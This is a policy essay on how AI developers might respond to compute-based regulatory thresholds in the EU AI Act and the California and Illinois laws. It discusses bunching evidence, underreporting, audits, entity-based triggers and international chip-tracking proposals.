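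Under Casper and colleagues' second principle, a developer need not count an open model that it obtained for free from someone else. Two partners could exploit this if one partly trained a model and published it, and the other finished the training. To close this loophole, Casper and colleagues define a developer to include separate legal entities in a formal partnership. They also suggest counting any model that the same developer released openly in roughly the previous six months, so that it can't exempt its own work by publishing it partway through training.

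Revenue tests give companies another reason to split up. SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control, so a large firm can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. But it doesn't count the revenue of investors without control. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from such investors but earned less than $500 million the year before has only the lighter duties, even if its model is as large as any competitor's.

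### Choosing where to train or release

A developer cannot avoid the EU's AI Act by training its model outside the EU, because the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Offering the model for free, or only through an online service, also counts as placing it on the market.

Keeping the model out of the EU does work, but the developer then loses its European customers. It must unequivocally exclude distribution and use in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. The company then has all of a provider's duties, although it may have had no part in training the model and know little about how it was made. Without a clear exclusion, the original developer remains responsible, even if it supplied the model only to a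 customer outside Europe.

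## Are AI developers changing what they train, or what they report?

No published study appears to show that a compute threshold has changed what an AI developer trains or what it reports. Developers keep finding ways to get more from less training compute, but they had commercial reasons to do so before any threshold existed. Tax economists could isolate a rule's effect because they had thousands of tax returns or company accounts, whereas the public evidence on AI models is a few dozen estimates of varying quality.

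### Why a bunching study would be weak

The natural test is to look for an excess of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, as economists looked for an excess of Spanish firms just below €6 million. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest available data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that lists 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that may have reached it. The list stops in mid-2025, before the EU's duties began, so it could only serve as a baseline.

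Six of the 33 models, including Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Their developers could have stayed below it with slightly smaller training runs, but they had little reason to before the duties applied.

With so few models, chance can easily look like bunching. Suppose the general pattern predicts ten models in a band just below the threshold, and there are 14. Chance alone would produce at least 14 about one time in seven. The same proportional excess among firms, 140 instead of 100, would occur by chance about one time in 10,000.

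The estimates are also too rough to place a model reliably on one side of a threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore easily appear anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

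Inferring compute from test scores has a worse problem, which is that it can hide a developer's response to the threshold. Suppose a developer wants to avoid the EU's duties and finds a way to match a 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP model with only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's scores would suggest 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a bunching study based on that estimate would miss the reduction in compute.

Little is known about how much compute was used to train the newest models. In September 2026, an Epoch AI online overview still listed Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The overview also estimates that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, which would have taken the record past 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed or developers have disclosed too little for anyone to estimate their larger runs.

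The European Commission is better informed, but developers have to notify it only about models that reach the threshold. A tax authority gets returns from people on both sides of a threshold, whereas the Commission would have to ask developers for figures on models just below 10^25 FLOP.

### The number of large models keeps rising

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They forecast 32 to 64 by the end of 2025 and 51 to 119 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's count in mid-2025 was 33, or up to 55 with uncertain cases, which was already within the range for the end of that year. The 2026 forecast is harder to check because Epoch AI has not extended its count, but it is consistent with press reports in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

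Far fewer models have passed the American figure of 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These figures cover only notable models and count a base model and its later variants as one.

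So thresholds have not stopped developers from building models above them, though some developers may still have stayed below. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that rules might deter developers from releasing large models, which would make their forecast too high. In principle, a shortfall from the forecast could reveal such a response. But if the law deterred a fifth of the 165 models in the median forecast, the remaining 132 would still be well within the forecast's range, so the shortfall would not be clear evidence of a response.

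Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which looks a little like a response to a threshold. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, they used less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. But the order only required developers to report to the government, which is a fairly light duty. xAI also probably started training Grok-3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while the order was in force. Grok-3 came out within weeks of the order's revocation, and a run of that size takes more than four months even with 100,000 chips each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

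### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Historically, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if this trend had continued. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

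The explanation is post-training, which follows pre-training and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they developed new post-training methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training give about the same result as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods.

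OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because this would have taken many more experiments while Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Epoch AI does not mention regulation as a reason.

OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but its overall use of compute did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and concludes that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. An economist who saw only the figure for the final training run might mistake a change in how OpenAI divided its compute for a cut in activity.

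A joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind uses OpenAI's o1 to illustrate how much the new methods can add. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. But some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered.

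The EU and California both count this extra training towards their thresholds, so a developer can't use it to hide compute. The extra training matters because it adds more capability per operation than pre-training does. That advantage may not last, because compute for reasoning training has been growing tenfold every three to five months, according to the article. At that pace, a stage that starts at 10% of pre-training compute matches it in less than half a year. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch AI's overview from that month gives no figure for its training compute.

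### A cost that developers want to cut anyway

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, anticipated this problem in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, where he contrasted compute with the size of a bank. A bank generally wants to grow, so a rule for large banks works against its aims. Compute is an expense, so a developer will use less of it if it can get the same results, even without a law. Ball concluded that thresholds strengthen an existing incentive. One of his examples was a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

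I think the contrast is too sharp. Employees are an expense too, and a firm would rather do the same work with fewer of them, yet economists can still study how French firms respond to a threshold of 50 employees. Developers also tend to use what they save to train larger models and run more experiments, as OpenAI's growing budget suggests. The more important difference is speed. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, as estimated earlier, a developer can produce the same model with about 60% less compute after a year. Few employers could cut their workforce by 60% in a year and maintain the same output.

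Ball's argument also means that a model below a threshold is poor evidence that its developer was responding to the law. It should still be possible to tell avoidance from cost-saving, because developers want to save money on runs of any size, whereas a threshold gives an extra reason to use less compute only to those who would otherwise end up slightly above it. Efficient training methods have spread among developers far above 10^25 FLOP as well as far below it, which suggests that saving money is the main motive.

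### Thinking longer instead of training longer

A developer can also make up for less training by using more compute for each answer. The simplest way is to have the model attempt a problem many times and select the best attempt. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, making ten times as many attempts improved the results as much as using five times the training compute. With ten times as many attempts, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, could therefore match one trained with 4.5 × 10^25.

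They estimate that for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can make up for using about 100 times less training compute, after which the gains usually level off. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. These estimates are approximate because they come from experiments that mostly had other aims.

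The EU and American thresholds ignore inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that using more of it requires no additional training compute, unlike fine-tuning or enlarging a model. A customer can also do this after the model's release, without the developer's involvement.

The developer may still use more compute in total. Pistillo and Villalobos put the normal inference compute of a 10^24 FLOP model at about 10^11 FLOP per token. By the same rule, a 10^26 FLOP model needs about 10^12. If the smaller model uses 100 to 1,000 times its normal amount to match the larger one, it needs 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per token. The developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but the extra inference uses up that saving after 1 trillion to 11 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 1 billion to 11 billion answers, which a service with 100 million daily users asking ten questions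 each would produce in one to eleven days.

So a company with a popular chatbot has good reason to train the larger model and accept the duties. Someone who needs only a few thousand very good answers does not, because the extra inference costs almost nothing compared with a large training run. This is a problem for a safety rule because someone who wants to break into a computer network or build a weapon may need very few answers.

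### When is a smaller model a real response?

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but uses 0.9 × 10^25 because of the EU threshold. This is a real response if the law is meant to limit compute. If the law is meant to find capable models, whether this is a real response depends on what happens to the model's capability.

| What the developer does | If compute is the target | If capability is the target |
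|---|---|---|
| Trains a smaller model by the same methods | Real response | Real response, but a small one |
| Trains a smaller model by better methods and loses no capability | Real response | Resembles avoidance |
| Trains a smaller model and gives it more time to answer | Real response | Resembles avoidance if the answers are as good |
| Trains the full model and reports 0.9 × 10^25 | Evasion | Evasion |

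Even in the first row, the model loses little capability. According to the figures behind Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed 15% rule for fine-tuning, cutting training compute from 1.2 to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would make the model's prediction errors about 4% larger. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at the rate given earlier, would make up for that in less than four months, so the real response amounts to a short delay.

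The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that a compute threshold encourages developers to get their models below it without making them less dangerous. Her objection applies to the second and third rows of the table. But if the developer would have adopted the better method anyway, the law did not cause the change, so the model is neither a real response nor avoidance. The available data can't distinguish this case from deliberate avoidance, because both produce an equally capable model below the threshold.

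The purpose of a compute threshold is not always clear. Bommasani and colleagues classify training compute as a measure of what a model costs to build, which policymakers have used as a proxy for some mixture of capability, misuse risk and harm. A threshold based on cost can also spare small companies from regulation. If that is the purpose, a developer that trains its model cheaply belongs below the threshold, however capable the model is.

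A developer's motive hardly matters for a rule against dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, treats a threshold as effective only if the models below it are not dangerous. A new training method can make models below the threshold dangerous even if its inventors were not responding to the AI Act.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the condition will become harder to meet. In its model of AI progress, each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, so the advantage of very large models over small ones shrinks over time. Developers would then give up less by staying below a threshold, and a regulator would learn less from knowing which developers were above it. This theoretical result depends on diminishing returns. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers still expect the most advanced capabilities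 to appear first among the biggest spenders on compute, which would keep a threshold useful for deciding which models to examine.

### Would a large developer lie about its total?

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that outright evasion is very unlikely. A company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance that someone would eventually find out.

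The argument is stronger at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25. At the price DeepSeek gave for V3's training, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million and 10^25 FLOP about $17 million. The argument is also stronger against hiding a training run than against underreporting its compute. A developer that declares 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25 does not have to hide the run, just as French firms did not have to hide any employees to declare 49.

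How much a developer risks by lying depends heavily on the law. Suppose the duties would cost a developer $5 million, and it treats lying as the gamble described earlier, caring only about the average result. In California, where the maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, lying pays unless the chance of detection is above 83%. In the EU, a company with $20 billion of annual turnover risks a fine of $600 million, so a chance of detection above 0.8% is enough to deter it. These figures leave out the customers, investors and staff a company might lose in a scandal, and those losses may well matter more than the Californian fine.

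A false compute figure may go undetected because the developer supplies it. In the tax evidence, people were much less honest about income that nobody else reported. But a large developer differs from a self-employed plumber in that many of its employees may know roughly how long a training run took and how many chips it used, and any of them could expose a false figure.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate a model's total training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters. An inspector can check one against the other. By the parameter formula, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the 2.788 million chip hours DeepSeek reported gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is plausible because it is roughly a third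 of what an H800 can do at 16-bit precision. A developer that wanted to understate its total would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. The check works only for runs the developer has declared, and the study treats undeclared runs as a separate problem.

Outsiders have much less evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use. But no estimate of a company's annual capacity could show whether it had understated one run near a threshold by 20%, because such a run is now tiny by comparison. For example, the data centre that Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, that many H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours and 10^26 in about four days.

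An honest developer's figure may also look false. Inflection, an American AI company, said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 puts that at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. But Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25, on the other side of the threshold, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. A dispute over compliance could easily depend on such a difference, or on which stages of training count.

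Developers would have less reason to report honestly if governments banned training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. The limits range from 10^24 FLOP, which would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, to 10^27 FLOP. As with smuggled chips, a developer that lies to get round a ban gains the whole value of the model, rather than just avoiding the cost of a duty. If the model is worth $1 billion and the fine is still $600 million, lying pays unless the chance of detection is above 62.5%, compared with 0.8% in the earlier example.

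Governments that agreed to such a limit would presumably inspect far more closely and punish violations more severely than the EU does now. They would have to, because the companies and states with the most to gain from a forbidden model would also have the most money to hide it. *The Closing Window* warns that advances in dispersed training, which spreads a run over many smaller sites, could make forbidden training runs harder to find.

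## What can rule-makers do to change the mix of responses?

Rule-makers can make one response more expensive, but some developers will switch to another response instead of complying. In the earlier worked example, firms turned to evasion when avoidance became too expensive. Legislators therefore have to consider which response each instrument makes harder and what developers would do instead. Alternatively, they can give developers less reason to escape the rule.

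### Information from someone other than the developer

People rarely hide wages from a tax authority, because employers report them too. For training compute, the closest equivalents to employers are cloud providers, data centre operators and chip sellers. At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip assumed earlier, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.6 million chip hours. A developer that rented its chips and declared only 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to explain the other 1.4 million chip hours on its cloud bill.

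The choice of who has to report can greatly affect evasion. Slemrod describes a study of American states that moved the collection of diesel tax from filling stations to distributors and then to fuel terminals. The revenue from a given tax rate changed, which suggests that evasion did too. He adds that a tax authority works more efficiently with a few large firms than with many small ones. There are few large cloud companies and chip sellers, so they would be convenient sources of reports on AI compute.

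They would be less independent than most employers, though. A cloud company may have invested in the developer whose usage it reports, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report on it. The largest developers also use so much computing that a training run near the threshold would be hard to detect from their total usage, so the operator would have to record what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran. Those records would expose a customer's commercial plans. Developers might then describe training as ordinary customer use, much as firms in Ecuador overstated their costs once their revenue became harder to hide.

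The compute-threshold laws in the EU, California, New York and now Illinois require the developer to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an American duty to notify the government of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, but that duty came from the executive order that President Trump later revoked. The export rule of November 2026 makes data centres' customers matter again, but only if they are headquartered in China.

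Employees and business customers can supply some of the missing information. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the European Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text from before final passage, protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. An engineer who knows only how many chips a run used might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

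Publicity may help too. When Norway put tax returns online, reported income rose by 2% to 3% in towns where people previously couldn't easily look up their neighbours, according to Slemrod. The EU must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and the Illinois text requires a list of the large developers that have filed with the state. Competitors could notice if a model or developer is missing from these lists.

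### Penalties and independent audits

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained its enforcement powers. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. In principle it could also ask for the compute total of a model just below 10^25 FLOP, which developers do not have to report unless asked.

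On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third American state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028, which leaves time to train auditors (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026).

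Under the Illinois text, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require that they stay on its premises and forbid copying. The state receives a version without the trade secrets. This protects confidential information but makes the auditor's work harder to check.

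The audit does little about evasion at the compute threshold, because it is required only of large developers, defined as those with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. If a developer falsely declares 0.9 × 10^26 operations, nobody checks the figure. Legislators could narrow this gap by requiring a short compute statement from every developer above, say, a third of the threshold. That would create a new threshold, but few developers would bother to avoid such a light duty.

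Fines matter more when detection is likely. The Illinois fines are modest. Failing to file the required disclosure costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Other violations, such as skipping the audit, cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Larger fines would deter more developers, but they are risky for honest ones when nobody agrees how to count compute. The EU offers some protection because the Commission must show a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine (the procedural rules are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database).

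Firms that comply bear most of the cost of checking. Slemrod estimates that the US income tax costs taxpayers about 10% of the revenue it raises in time and fees, and that running the tax authority costs about 0.6%. A government can appear inexpensive to run by shifting work to the people it regulates. Under the Illinois text, developers will pay for their auditors and also share the state's administrative costs.

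### Looking past the form of an arrangement

Better information doesn't stop a developer that reports truthfully but has arranged its affairs to stay below the threshold. Many tax systems address this with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority ignore an arrangement whose main purpose was to gain a tax advantage. A similar rule in an AI law could let the regulator treat two companies as one developer if they split a training run only so that neither would be responsible for the total. The Illinois text already does some of this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

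A purpose test works less well against a developer that trains with less compute, because the regulator could rarely prove that the developer's main motive was to avoid the law rather than to save money. Punishing a developer for training efficiently would also be perverse.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP without having to establish the developer's motive for staying under the threshold. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel, made up of 60 outside experts, can alert the Commission to a model that seems to qualify, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer. *Recital 113* of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends the power to models whose developers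 failed to notify the Commission, so designation also works against evasion.

The drawback is that a developer below the threshold can no longer be certain that the heavier duties don't apply to it. It may respond by publishing fewer test results or spreading its users over several models, to attract less attention. The Commission also has to examine models one at a time. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a designated developer with new reasons can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Each request takes up staff who could be looking for other models to designate.

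### Covering models that are already on the market

A law that permanently exempts existing models rewards developers for releasing early. The EU instead gives older models until August 2027 to comply, so releasing early only delays the duties. Until then, enforcement is harder because the Commission has to know when each model came out to tell which duties apply, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

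Duties that apply to the developer leave less room for retiming. In the Illinois text, a large developer's safety framework must cover its frontier models whatever their release dates. The report on each model is easier to avoid, because it is required only when the developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The developer's own framework sets out how it decides which changes are substantial, so a company could keep updating an old model in steps it considers too small to report.

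Applying new duties to old models also has drawbacks. A developer may no longer have the records it needs, or may withdraw an old model that its customers still use. These problems will be more common the shorter the transition is.

### Making the threshold less worth avoiding

Developers have less reason to use any of these routes if crossing the threshold costs them less. In the earlier worked example, the rule cost 10 for every firm above the threshold. Suppose the legislator divides that rule into three parts, which cost 3.3 each and start at 100, 200 and 400 units of size. Setting up a second company costs at least 3 plus an amount that rises with the firm's size above the threshold, and lying costs more than 6, so neither is worthwhile at any step. Firms up to about 8% above each threshold still reduce their actual size to get below it, and all the others comply with the duties for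 their size.

The drawback is that firms between 100 and 400 no longer face all the duties. Graduation therefore suits rules whose parts are useful on their own, such as a notice for medium-sized models and outside testing for large ones. It also creates more boundaries to enforce. Slemrod notes that tax law could make payments to a company's investors 38% or 73% deductible, depending on how closely the investment resembles a loan, but in practice they are deductible in full or not at all.

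A legislator can also set the threshold in a range where few developers plan to train models. Suppose the largest existing model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its successors will take 2.5 × 10^27. With a threshold of 10^27, the leading developers would have to cut their planned compute by 60% to stay below it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would put them about seven months behind. But other developers will reach 10^27 gradually over the following years, so the gap in sizes will discourage avoidance only for a while.

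That is one reason to revise thresholds regularly. The Commission can amend the EU's figure itself, citing more efficient algorithms or hardware, whereas California's law requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Deciding whether to raise or lower the figure is harder. It would have to rise 125-fold in three years to keep covering only the largest models, at the growth rate above, but fall to a sixteenth of its current level to keep covering models of the same capability, at the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier.

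Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, up from about 30 in 2027. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 would therefore bring in many more models, some of them from fairly small companies. Changing it often would also cause problems, because developers plan training runs months ahead and each announced change gives them another chance to release a model before it takes effect.

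The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to commission a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and updated over time. This would remove the incentive to use less compute just to avoid regulation, but it could discourage testing if developers take on duties only when a test finds a dangerous capability.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make that objection to capability triggers, and they think compute triggers are failing too. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also argue that developers can exploit unsettled rules for counting compute to stay just below a threshold, and that regulators may respond with investigations that burden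 companies without making anyone safer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that many dangers depend on the company as a whole. A thief could steal the secret of a powerful training method, an employee could sabotage the firm's security, or dozens of small models could work together as one system. A rule for each model above a threshold would miss all three. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank makes a mistake, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

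A company-based trigger stops developers from avoiding the law through distillation or efficient training, because they remain covered however little compute a model takes. It also removes the question of what counts as a new model, because a developer can report on all its models at regular intervals. But it gives companies a reason to rearrange their spending and ownership. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements. Banking regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious.

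The reply is convincing for a developer that moves its researchers into a subsidiary, but weaker when the parties are independent. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on staff and $600 million on computing. If its cloud supplier charges only $350 million and takes shares for the rest, cash spending falls from $1.2 billion to $950 million. Whether that gets the developer below $1 billion depends on how the law defines spending. That is an accounting problem, and accountants have more practice at solving it than AI regulators have at counting operations.

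Firms can adjust revenue in similar ways, as the Spanish firms just below €6 million showed. California and Illinois use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer near $500 million could delay a few contracts until January. Banks, which Ball and Ramakrishnan take as a model, similarly shrink in December because regulators measure them then. A developer that grows from $100 million to $2 billion in a year would have only the lighter duties until the next year, even if it did nothing to time its revenue. Averaging over several years would weaken the incentive to shift revenue between years but would also delay the heavier duties further for fast-growing developers.

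Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if small developers can eventually build models that help people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss them. No accounting rule would close this gap, and the two writers have no good answer to it. A law could cover any developer above either a spending limit or a compute threshold, so that a developer would have to stay below both to escape. The heavier duties in California and Illinois apply only to developers above both limits, so a developer can escape them by staying below either one.

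### International licences and caps

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Brussels was considering a global AI agreement in November 2026. An agreement based on compute might require a notice for medium-sized training runs, a licence for large ones and a ban on the largest. Developers have more to gain from getting round a ban than a duty, so the rules for counting compute would matter more than they do now. If one country counted private training text and another didn't, the second would in effect have a higher cap.

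Such differences would attract training runs, much as Puerto Rico's tax exemption attracted drug companies. Developers can't easily escape most current laws by moving. Crowell & Moring note that the American state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. This works because developers want customers there. A cap on training is less effective against a developer that trains abroad and uses the model only internally, and renting chips in another country is much easier than moving a factory.

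Belfield proposes dealing with this by controlling the supply of chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country regulates large training runs properly. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Within a country, the government could likewise refuse large numbers of chips to a company that didn't comply. Every advanced chip would have an identity number in a register, and inspectors would randomly check who held the chips.

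Data centres would also send auditors anonymised reports on how much their chips were working. In one method that Belfield describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Suppose a secret run uses 10,000 of a country's million registered chips. If the auditor sent puzzles to 300 chips, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was part of the secret run. But a chip that is busy with legitimate work might also respond late, so the auditor would need reliable records of that work to interpret a late response.

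| What the developer does | Would Belfield's checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| Hides a large run in a registered data centre | Probably, if the auditor can account for legitimate use |
| Declares a run but understates its compute | Only if the auditor can link chip use to that run |
| Trains on smuggled chips | Random checks may show that chips are missing, but not where they went |
| Spreads a run over several data centres | Only if auditors combine the reports |
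| Moves to a country outside the agreement | The import ban makes this harder, but not for chips already there |
| Distils a stronger model or trains more efficiently | No, because the compute really is below the limit |
| Releases a model before the agreement starts | No |

The checks are therefore much better at finding evasion than avoidance, and making evasion harder would push more developers towards distillation and similar methods. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites. He expects it to take years or decades to build. Even if it worked, honest companies would have to submit to inspections and might have to wait for approval before a run. Auditors who saw the usage reports could also learn how fast a competitor was growing, even without seeing what its chips computed.

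The threat to withhold chips also works only on countries that can't make their own. China, which has already restricted imports of American chips to promote domestic ones, might readily accept being denied chips in order to stay outside the agreement.
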